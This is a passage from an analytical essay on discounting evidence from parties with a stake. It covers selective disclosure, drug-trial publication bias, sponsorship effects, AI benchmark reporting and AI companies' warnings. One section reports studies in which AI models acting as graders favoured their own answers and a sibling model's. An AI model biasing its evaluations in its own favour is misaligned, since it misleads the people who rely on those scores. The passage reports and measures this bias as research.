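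The accounting scholar Ronald Dye gave one reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). The argument assumes that everyone knows the firm has evidence, but sometimes it has none. To outsiders, a firm that never ran a test looks the same as one that failed it and stayed silent, and it usually can't prove that it didn't run the test. A firm with bad results can therefore withhold them and be taken for one that has no results.

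Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what a reader should believe after silence from a party that wants to look good:

belief after silence = w × prior + (1 − w) × average belief that the withheld evidence would justify

Here w is the probability that a silent party has no evidence. If p is the probability that the party has evidence, and F is the probability that such evidence is bad enough to withhold, then

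w = (1 − p) / (1 − p + pF)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being able to pass a certain safety test, and there is an 80% chance that its developer ran the test. The developer would publish a pass and withhold a failure. Readers would then see no result if the test wasn't run, which has a 20% chance, or if the model failed it, which has a 40% chance. If no result appears, the probability that the test wasn't run is 0.2/0.6, or one-third. In that case, the model still has a 50% chance of being able to pass. If the test was run, the model must have failed. Silence therefore lowers the reader's belief that the model can pass from 50% to one-third of 50%, or about 17%.

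Counting cases gives the same figure. Of 100 such models, 50 would pass and 50 would fail. Developers test 80 of them and publish the 40 passes. The 60 models with no published result are the 50 that would fail, tested or not, and 10 untested models that would pass, and 10 out of 60 is 17%. If the probability that the developer ran the test were only 0.3, the belief that the model would pass would fall only to 41%.

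In this simple case, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 − p, the probability that nobody ran the test. The table shows the results for two starting beliefs.

| Probability that the developer ran the test | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief after silence, starting at 50% | Belief after silence, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 41% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% | 44% |
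| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 17% |

How much readers can infer from a missing result depends mainly on how likely the party was to have looked for it. If a developer reported a well-known benchmark for its last four models but omits it for the fifth, it has almost certainly run the test, which is reason to suspect a poor score. If a developer has published nothing on a test that an academic group devised last month, it may never have run it. People who complain that a company "hasn't released" a figure often don't consider whether the company has it.

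### Too much trust in silence

Jin and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. In their main experiment, 324 participants played 45 rounds in pairs. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the guesser earned more when it was closer to the secret number, so they had the same conflict as a firm and its customers.

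Players reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s, between 42% and 50% of the 2s, and about 11% of the 1s. Silence therefore usually meant a low number, but not always a 1. In the two groups that never learned whether their guesses were right, the unreported numbers averaged 1.73 and 1.80, while the guesses averaged 2.24 and 2.28, about half a point too high on a five-point scale. This made it profitable to hide a 2, which is why the unravelling stopped before it reached the lowest numbers.

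The mistake was hard to remove. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues gave some players one more decision with ten times the usual reward, and the guessers did about as badly as before. Telling players how often people had reported each number did not significantly improve their guesses either. Showing players the true number immediately after every round did help. By the last 15 rounds, their guesses averaged 1.50, almost matching the unreported numbers' average of 1.46. In the group that had no feedback and never swapped roles, guesses in those rounds still averaged 2.18, against a true average of 1.59.

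Readers of AI announcements are mostly in the position of the players without feedback, since they may not learn what a company left out until years later, if ever. It therefore makes sense to lower one's belief after a suspicious silence by more than feels natural. However, the experiment removed Dye's complication, because its silent players always had a number to report.

People also fail to connect what a party reveals with what it leaves out. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could reveal two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected readers to be suspicious if they revealed one attribute and hid the other. The readers did not become more suspicious. But when a company publishes its model's scores for coding and leaves out those for dangerous behaviour, the usual excuses for silence are less plausible,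 because the company has shown that it has a testing team and is willing to publish.

### Trials that never reached the journals

Drug research has an unusually complete record of withheld results. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, even if they never publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used the agency's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

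| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The journals contained 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared to be positive. The FDA considered 51% of the full set of trials positive. The published papers also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. All 12 drugs still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each, so the right correction was to assume a smaller benefit rather than reject the published evidence or accept it at face value.

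The counts also show how much each kind of evidence was worth. A doctor who knew that a trial had taken place but could find no publication should have assumed that it had gone badly, as 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had. Of the 48 trials whose papers reported success, the FDA judged only 37 successful. Such a paper had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favor of success, because 97% of the successful trials and 31% of the others led to one.

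Most doctors could not make the first of these inferences because they didn't know the unpublished trials existed. The FDA knew because it had a list of trials. Public registration of trials in advance gives everyone that list, so anyone can notice when results are missing. Practice has improved since. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues found that journals had reported nearly half of the negative trials of four newer antidepressants as negative. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or editors had rejected them, so the companies' stake may not explain the whole gap. Selective publication is still one likely cause of the funding effect, the measured tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor.

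No public agency holds a comparable list of the tests that AI developers run. Outsiders can sometimes infer from a company's earlier reports or its written safety policy that a test took place, but otherwise they are in the same position as the doctors.

### Gaps that nearly every developer leaves

A company's silence is suspicious when many others publish, but it is much less informative about that company when hardly anyone does. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, mostly by outsiders, and interviewed developers. They looked for evidence on topics such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside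 researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't make up for the developers' silence about where training data came from, what a model cost, or who moderated content.

A developer knows what it spends on electricity, so Dye's excuse hardly applies, but there are other reasons for silence. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed tended to give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. Publishing details of training could also help rivals. If firms with good figures often don't publish them, readers should draw a weaker conclusion from a missing figure. If q is the probability that a firm with a good result publishes it, the ratio of silence becomes 1 − pq. When p is 0.95 and q is 1, silence lowers a reader's belief that a firm's energy use is modest from 50% to 5%. When q is 0.2, silence lowers that belief only to 45%.

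The general lack of figures is a better reason to require disclosure than to suspect a particular firm. Once disclosure is required, q is close to 1, and readers can infer much more from a firm's failure to publish its figures. A weaker form of this effect occurs whenever most of a company's rivals start to report something voluntarily.

### What opponents add

Milgrom and the economist John Roberts found in *Relying on the information of interested parties* (1986) that a reader can reach the right decision with just one interested party, provided that she knows what it wants and what evidence it must have. She can assume whatever is worst for the party and consistent with what it has shown her, which forces it to show the rest. A less sophisticated reader can do equally well if several parties compete and, for every wrong conclusion she might reach, at least one of them would gain by correcting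 it and has the evidence to do so.

The last condition is hard to meet. As Kartik and colleagues note, most work on competing parties, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes that the parties all have the same information. A campaigner who doubts a company's safety claims rarely has access to its internal tests. The parties' interests may also be less opposed than they look. Developers and safety campaigners disagree about a lot, but both tend to gain when people think AI is powerful, so neither has much reason to look for evidence that a new ability is exaggerated. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about courts, which assume that each case has two sides and that one of them will want to present any given fact. He thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but many real questions have more.

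Adding an opponent can even leave the reader worse off. Kartik and colleagues assume that each party draws independent evidence about the same question and that publishing it has a downside, such as legal review or the loss of a trade secret. In their example, the reader starts at 50%. Each party has evidence with probability 0.8, which is conclusive 30% of the time and otherwise moves the reader only to 70% or 30%. Publishing lowers a party's payoff by 0.36, on a scale where moving the reader from 0% to 100% is worth 1.

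A single party that wants a high belief will publish both its conclusive and its moderately favourable evidence. When a second party with the opposite aim joins in, both publish only conclusive evidence. The reader now learns the truth for certain 24% of the time and otherwise remains at 50%. Her average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. (It would be 0.25 if she heard nothing at all.)

A party with moderately good evidence knows that if it says nothing, the reader will think too poorly of its case. When there is another source, the party expects that source's evidence, on average, to bring the reader closer to what the party believes is true. Silence then does the party less harm, so it would rather save the cost of publishing.

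The loss in this example is small, and Kartik and colleagues chose the numbers to prove that a loss is possible. When publishing costs nothing and the parties' evidence is independent, another party always helps. It helps even more when hiding evidence is costly, because each party then publishes more when the other does. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries. Such penalties give readers a better reason than the existence of a critic to trust that a silent company has nothing to hide.

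### Former employees who cannot speak

Former employees are often the people best placed to contradict an AI company, but their silence can be reassuring only if they were free to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

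Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. If former staff are free to speak, the chance that none of them complains publicly is 30% if there is a problem and 95% if there isn't. Hearing no complaints then lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 7%. But if the company has staff sign agreements not to criticize it, and these raise the chance of silence about a real problem to 90%, the estimate falls only to 19%. Secret agreements do the most damage, because readers who don't know about them still find the silence reassuring.

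After the report, OpenAI said that it would not take back earned shares and released most former employees from the terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish said that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Both changes make the silence of former staff more informative. Their silence is still weaker evidence than it looks, because confidentiality agreements remain in force, and former staff who own shares or hope to work in the industry again have other reasons to keep quiet.

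The law protects reports to the authorities more than it protects public criticism. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling the Commission about possible breaches of securities law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to silence employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or senior colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The Act does not give them the same protection if they go to a newspaper, and this part of it does not cover many other employees. An official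 who has received no reports therefore has more reason to be reassured than a member of the public who has read no complaints.

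## How much a stake changes measured results

A company that publishes all its results can still influence them, because it decides what to test, what to compare it with and how to score it. The best measurements of this influence come from medicine, where manufacturers and independent groups often study the same kinds of treatment and usually say who paid.

### What medicine has measured

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, these papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

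Cochrane reports risk ratios, which are the share of sponsored studies that favour the product divided by the share of other studies that do. For results about whether the product works, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 60% of other studies had favourable results, about 76% of sponsored ones would. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared results about harm, and the interval for those ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to be useful.

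Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). Readers can avoid some of the bias by looking at a study's results and ignoring its conclusions.

Checking whether a study was well run does not remove the rest of the bias. The Cochrane reviewers compared sponsored studies with the others on the usual safeguards, such as random assignment to treatments and patient follow-up. They found no difference, except that sponsored studies more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. They concluded that standard quality checks could not explain the bias. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found a similar pattern in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without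 industry sponsorship, though most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias. Four sponsored reviews are far too few to measure the size of the effect.

The searches for the Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, and for the journal version with the same title, stopped in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has newer figures. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The paper gives this as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the risk ratio from the same counts is 1.15. When most results are favourable, an odds ratio makes the difference look much larger than a risk ratio does, so it matters which one a headline uses.

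The size of the effect varies widely between fields:

- **Drinks.** Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of studies of milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid. None of the 16 intervention studies that industry alone had funded had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.
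- **The cost-effectiveness of statins.** *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that none of 54 sponsored studies reached an unfavourable or neutral conclusion about these cholesterol-lowering drugs, while 13 of 35 others did.
- **Statins in animals.** *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse for measured effects, as its title says. Sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). One possible explanation is that a company wants accurate results at this stage, because it would rather find out that a drug fails before paying for human trials.

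A stake matters most on questions where reasonable choices lead to different answers, because a sponsor has little to gain from slanting clear evidence. In the cost-effectiveness studies, 11 of the 13 unfavourable or neutral conclusions concerned people who did not yet have heart disease, for whom the benefit is smaller and the answer depends more on assumptions. For patients who already had heart disease, 14 of the 16 non-sponsored studies were also favourable.

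### How a result shifts without fraud

The Cochrane reviewers named several ways in which a sponsor can influence a study, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). These include how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, analyses the data and words the conclusions. It can also leave results unpublished, as the antidepressant companies did. Four of the choices matter especially for AI:

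- **The comparator.** A new drug may beat a placebo and still be worse than an older drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug.
- **The outcome.** A trial may measure pain, sleep, mobility and time off work. If a product does nothing and each of ten independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking like a success, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A plan written beforehand helps only if the company keeps to it, and the same paper cites discrepancies between the protocols of company-sponsored trials and the published reports.
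- **The settings.** The dose, the length of the trial and the choice of patients can all favour one treatment. For example, a rival drug will look weak at too low a dose and cause more side effects at too high a dose.
- **The wording.** Researchers can describe the same small difference as "promising" or "of doubtful value".

None of these choices requires anyone to report a false number, and a researcher can make each one for good reasons. The sponsor also chooses the question. In an analysis described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry focused on lack of exercise and 10% on highly processed food. Even if every one of those projects were accurate, together they would still give a misleading picture.

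### From a bias to a discount

Suppose an independent study has a favourable result 80% of the time if a product works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the manufacturer's choices raise the rate to 40% when the product doesn't work and leave it at 80% when it does, the ratio falls to 2. Someone who initially gave the product a 20% chance of working would then raise that to only 33% after a favourable result, instead of 50%.

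| Favourable results when the product doesn't work | Likelihood ratio | New belief, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% |

A little freedom in what to report is enough to produce a discount of this kind. If a company measures two independent outcomes, each with these 80% and 20% rates, and reports only the better one, it will have a favourable result for 96% of products that work and 36% of those that don't. A favourable result is then about 2.7 times as likely for a product that works. The discount is slightly smaller than in the main example because the second measurement also gives some working products a favourable result after an unlucky first one.

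A risk ratio that looks small can therefore mean that a favourable result is much weaker evidence. If half of all products work and 80% of those get favourable results, raising the rate of favourable results among products that don't work from 20% to 40% raises the overall share from 50% to 60%. The risk ratio is only 1.2, slightly below Cochrane's, but the likelihood ratio falls by half, from 4 to 2.

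The calculation doesn't work as well in the other direction, because manufacturers might get more favourable results by testing better products. Suppose independent studies have the 80% and 20% rates, and half of the products they test work. If manufacturers' studies had the same rates but 72.5% of their products worked, the risk ratio would be 1.27, and their results would deserve no discount. If only half of their products worked, their false rate would have to be 47% to produce the same risk ratio, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.7. Cochrane's figure is consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

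Other evidence suggests that bias explains at least part of it. Sponsored studies' conclusions match their own results less often, which better products would not explain. The cost-effectiveness studies all concerned statins, so the choice of product can't easily explain their results either, although they may have looked at different patients and prices.

### AI scores that only one party reports

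AI research has no equivalent of the Cochrane review, partly because two parties seldom test the same model on the same benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks). Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.

That party is not always the developer, since many results come from leaderboards run by outsiders. Results from the developer alone were most common for benchmarks of multi-step tasks (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. These percentages may not hold for AI reporting as a whole, because the collection depends on which sources the project imported.

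Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). But among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a difference that large, so quoting the higher figure as the chance that any AI score is wrong would be misleading. The 5% threshold also does not account for the random variation between one party's repeated runs of the same test.

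If a developer reports 80% and an outsider reports 70%, the developer may have chosen flattering settings or the outsider may have set the model up badly, so the difference alone doesn't show that anyone is biased. Readers usually can't tell what happened because the reports leave out the settings. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test and outsiders gave 16.6% of them, which is still too few to settle most disagreements.

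Test settings can matter far more than a 5% threshold suggests. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and traced the causes of odd scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the test limited answers to five tokens (pieces of text) and the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. The model scored 81.4% when the limit was raised to 16.

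An error can also inflate a score. Google's Gemma-4 appeared to get 100% on one task because the official formula ignored answers it couldn't parse. It had parsed only two of 1,000 answers, both correct. Counting the unparsed answers as wrong gave 0.2%, and a standardised procedure gave 70.9%. When Berriche and colleagues applied that procedure to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

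These errors can occur without a stake, but a stake can affect who finds them. A team whose own model scores 0.3% will look for the fault immediately, but it has less reason to look when a rival's model gets that score. The official settings of the benchmark RedSage-Bench stopped the model Qwen3.6 before it answered, which lowered its score by 85.9 percentage points. The benchmark's makers also make a competing model. Nothing in the audit suggests that they meant to harm Qwen3.6, and they may never have tested it. But if each team fixes only the faults that hurt its own model, its comparisons will favour that model even if everyone acts honestly.

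### What developers' technical reports leave untested

A developer's technical report usually compares a new model with its rivals, so the choice of comparator matters as much as it does in a drug trial. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under one set of conditions. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different conditions. Eight reports included some evaluation by a third party.

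Rerunning rival models is better than copying their scores, and "Mistral 7B" reruns all the models it compares. But the developer still chooses the test conditions, so rerunning removes only accidental differences in how the models are tested.

Türkoğlu also checked claims that a new design or training method had improved the model. The proper test is to train the model with and without the change and keep everything else the same. Of 73 such claims, 19 had this test, 20 had a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 had no comparison. Türkoğlu cites earlier work in which most proposed changes to the standard design of language models brought no improvement when researchers tried them in one shared system. An untested claim may still be true, but a reader should start out fairly doubtful that any particular change helped, even when the finished model is excellent.

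Some reports do much better than this. The one for a model called OLMoE makes four such claims and tests each properly. Training a large model twice is also expensive, so a missing test doesn't necessarily mean the developer expected to fail it.

Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read the 40 reports, and a third from xAI settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that the models' quotations were genuine, but no human has checked their judgements. The models' developers compete with many of the companies whose reports were being judged. The counts are probably good enough to show that proper tests are uncommon, but not to compare one developer with another.

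Published research papers would be the closest match to Cochrane's material, but nobody seems to have compared company-funded and independent AI papers by whether their results favour the funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines citations instead, using about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry funded 9% of the papers in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and recent work.

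High citation rates mean that company-funded work has more influence on what other researchers read and study, much as food companies can influence which causes of obesity get attention. These rates aren't evidence of bias, because companies may fund better research or give it more computing power.

### AI systems that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers to questions that have no simple answer key. The grader may be the model being tested or a closely related one, and could then favor that model's answers even though it has no financial stake.

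*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 real requests from scientists. Three models then scored the work out of 10 without being told which model had produced it. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. The third was Qwen3.8 Max.

A judge's high score for itself could just mean that its work was good, and a generous judge would give everyone high scores. The researchers therefore measured self-preference as follows:

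self-preference = (judge's score for itself − its average score for others) − (the other judges' score for it − their average score for others)

In the published averages, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models about 5.05, a gap of 2.85. The other two judges gave it about 8.10 and the other models about 6.09, a gap of about 2.02. The gap was therefore 0.83 points larger when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. For Grok 4.5, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.11 points.

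GPT-5.6 Sol therefore judged other models strictly and itself much less strictly. It came first with an average of 8.04, 0.42 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Without the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave as a judge, Claude Opus 5 would have won by about 0.1. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 only 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. GPT-5.6 Sol also favored GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, by 1.10 points, and ranked it second while both other judges ranked it fourth.

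Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether the judge was responding to a familiar style or applying a different standard of quality. The judges as a group flagged overclaiming much less often in the two OpenAI models than in Claude Opus 5. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives overclaiming more weight than the other judges do, its scores could reflect a standard that OpenAI trained into the judge and two of the contestants. That shared standard would still make the scores a poor basis for deciding which company's model is best.

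The researchers work for K-Dense, which sells an AI service for scientists. Their finding that no model met the standard for acceptable work under all three judges could help the company sell its service, which adds tools to such models. The benefit to K-Dense of exposing bias in one judge is less clear, so there is less reason to discount that result.

Self-preference also appears when models grade answers against a reference. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, asked eleven open-weight models to answer questions about pictures and then grade one another against a reference answer. After the researchers adjusted for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. The bias was therefore largest in what was probably the weakest model, which makes weak models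 look closer to strong ones. A majority vote of all eleven judges agreed with humans on 96% of 400 sampled conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

In these experiments, Grok 4.5 showed almost no bias and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a bias of 0.83 points on the same tasks, so each AI judge needs its own test rather than a single correction applied to all of them. The simplest remedy is to add judges from companies with no model in the comparison. Such judges would also be a useful check on Anthropic's automation index, in which a Claude model rated how much of the company's research Claude had done.

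Neither experiment tested whether an assistant favours its developer when a user asks for advice, for example about which company takes safety most seriously. A model could prefer its own style of answer without praising the company that made it. Claude gave Amodei's coding forecast an F, but one answer is weak evidence of how it usually treats Anthropic.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

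People can badly misjudge AI even when they have little to gain from the answer. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and paid them $150 an hour either way.

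Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had also expected a cut, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

METR paid the programmers for their time, so the programmers had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. They may have liked the tools or found the work less tiring, and mistaken this for speed. Surveys that ask an AI company's employees how much faster AI makes them have the same weakness, and are also open to bias from the employees' shares and loyalty. Surveying people without a stake would remove only that bias.

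The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Among programmers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have made this worse. Even a randomised trial will underestimate the benefit if the people and tasks that benefit most are missing. METR judged it likely that AI was by then speeding programmers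 up, and said it would change the design. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of current AI, but the gap between what people felt and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

### Why the medical figures don't transfer

Cochrane's figure of 1.27 describes how often studies reach a favourable verdict, so it can't be used to adjust an AI company's benchmark scores. Dividing a developer's score of 76% by 1.27 gives 60%, which has no useful meaning. Even for yes-or-no claims, there is no single medical discount to apply, because the figures range from a reversed effect in animal studies of statins to several times the odds of a favourable verdict in studies of drinks.

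A drug company usually has to choose its main outcome and doses before a trial begins, and the drug stays the same for years. An AI developer can change its prompts and settings after seeing a score, and may replace the model before anyone repeats the test. These differences would tend to make the bias larger in AI. But customers can try a released model on their own work the same day, while a patient can't learn a drug's average effect by taking it. That should make the bias smaller for everyday abilities, though not for rare dangerous behaviour.

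Even the direction can differ, because a drug company, unlike an AI developer, almost never gains from making its product look dangerous.

Measuring the bias in AI properly would require many pairs of results in which a developer and an outsider tested the same version of a model and both published their settings. Until someone collects them, a reader has to try several discounts and see whether the choice changes their decision. For example, an independent tester might report a favourable result 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the result instead comes from a developer's launch announcement, and the developer's stake raises the false favourable rate to 30%, a reader who was 20% confident in the claim should end at 40%. If the stake raises the rate to 60%, the reader should end at 25%. Someone who would buy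 the product at 40% but not at 25% needs an independent test before deciding, while someone who would only buy it above 50% can already decline.

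## Warnings and admissions by people with a stake

Sponsored drug trials and self-graded AI tests tend to err in favor of whoever paid for the trial or built the model. A statement against interest deserves more weight because the speaker's stake doesn't explain it. For example, if a developer reports that its own model failed a safety test, readers can't attribute the report to a wish to sell the model. In the earlier formula for an unreliable source, when *r* is 0.5, the ratio is 2 for a statement that the source would make because of its stake whatever the facts, and 11 for one that it would make for that reason only 10% of the time.

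It is often hard to tell whether a statement about AI harms the speaker's interests, because a warning can also work as advertising.

### Damaging statements in court

American courts have had to decide which statements count as being against the speaker's interest. They normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes one exception, for statements against interest by speakers who can't or won't testify. The statement must, "when made", have gone so strongly against the speaker's financial or property interests, done so much to defeat their claim against someone else, or so exposed them to legal liability that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The drafting committee reasoned that people do not make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied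 for good reason that they are true".

The committee also wanted to include statements that would expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", and considered avoiding these as strong a motive as money. The House of Representatives removed that part because it did not consider such statements trustworthy enough, and the Senate accepted the change. Much of what AI executives admit embarrasses them but doesn't cost them money, so it would not meet the standard Congress adopted.

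The audience matters too. The committee noted that a suspect in custody who admits guilt and implicates someone else may be trying to please the authorities, but the same words spoken to an acquaintance would easily qualify.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a confession of this kind in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, because "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," as Justice O'Connor wrote. When Harris admitted that he knew about the cocaine, he gave up his only real defence. But blaming Williamson might have earned him a shorter sentence, and his first account of where the drugs came from had already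 turned out to be false.

Readers can treat a company's statement in the same way, giving extra weight to the damaging admission but not to the claims around it. This takes some effort, because admissions make people less suspicious of everything else. According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, studies going back to the 1940s show that acknowledging an argument's weaknesses makes it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences.

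### Acts that cost more than words

A costly signal is an act that is worth its cost to someone who believes what it conveys, but not to someone who is pretending. Suppose an employee must give up $1 million of shares to resign in protest. Someone who only wants publicity, and values it at $200,000, will stay. Someone who thinks the work could kill people may leave. If the shares were worth only $50,000, both might leave, so the resignation would be much weaker evidence of sincere concern.

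The table uses invented probabilities to compare a company's warning with an employee's resignation. The company often warns even when there is no danger, because warnings bring it attention. The employee rarely resigns even when the danger is real, but does so ten times as often as when there is none.

| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief, starting at 20% |
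|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| An employee resigns at great cost | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |

Most of the public argument about AI companies' warnings is over the 60% in the first row. People who regard the warnings as marketing think it should be closer to 90%, which would make the warnings worthless as evidence. People who think warnings hurt the companies would put it much lower.

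### Do warnings help AI companies?

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Brennan (2026), in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*, reported that Irish experts also questioned the evidence behind the warning. The objection about evidence would matter whoever had issued the warning, but the charge of marketing depends on whether Anthropic gains from frightening people.

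Mafinyani (2026), in *Too dangerous to release, too valuable to question*, argues that Anthropic gained a great deal from warning about its own model. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. In April it announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and was too dangerous for general release. Trading in its existing shares then implied a value of more than $1 trillion. Mafinyani attributes the rise to the announcement, but investors may have been responding to what Mythos could do or to Anthropic's growing sales.

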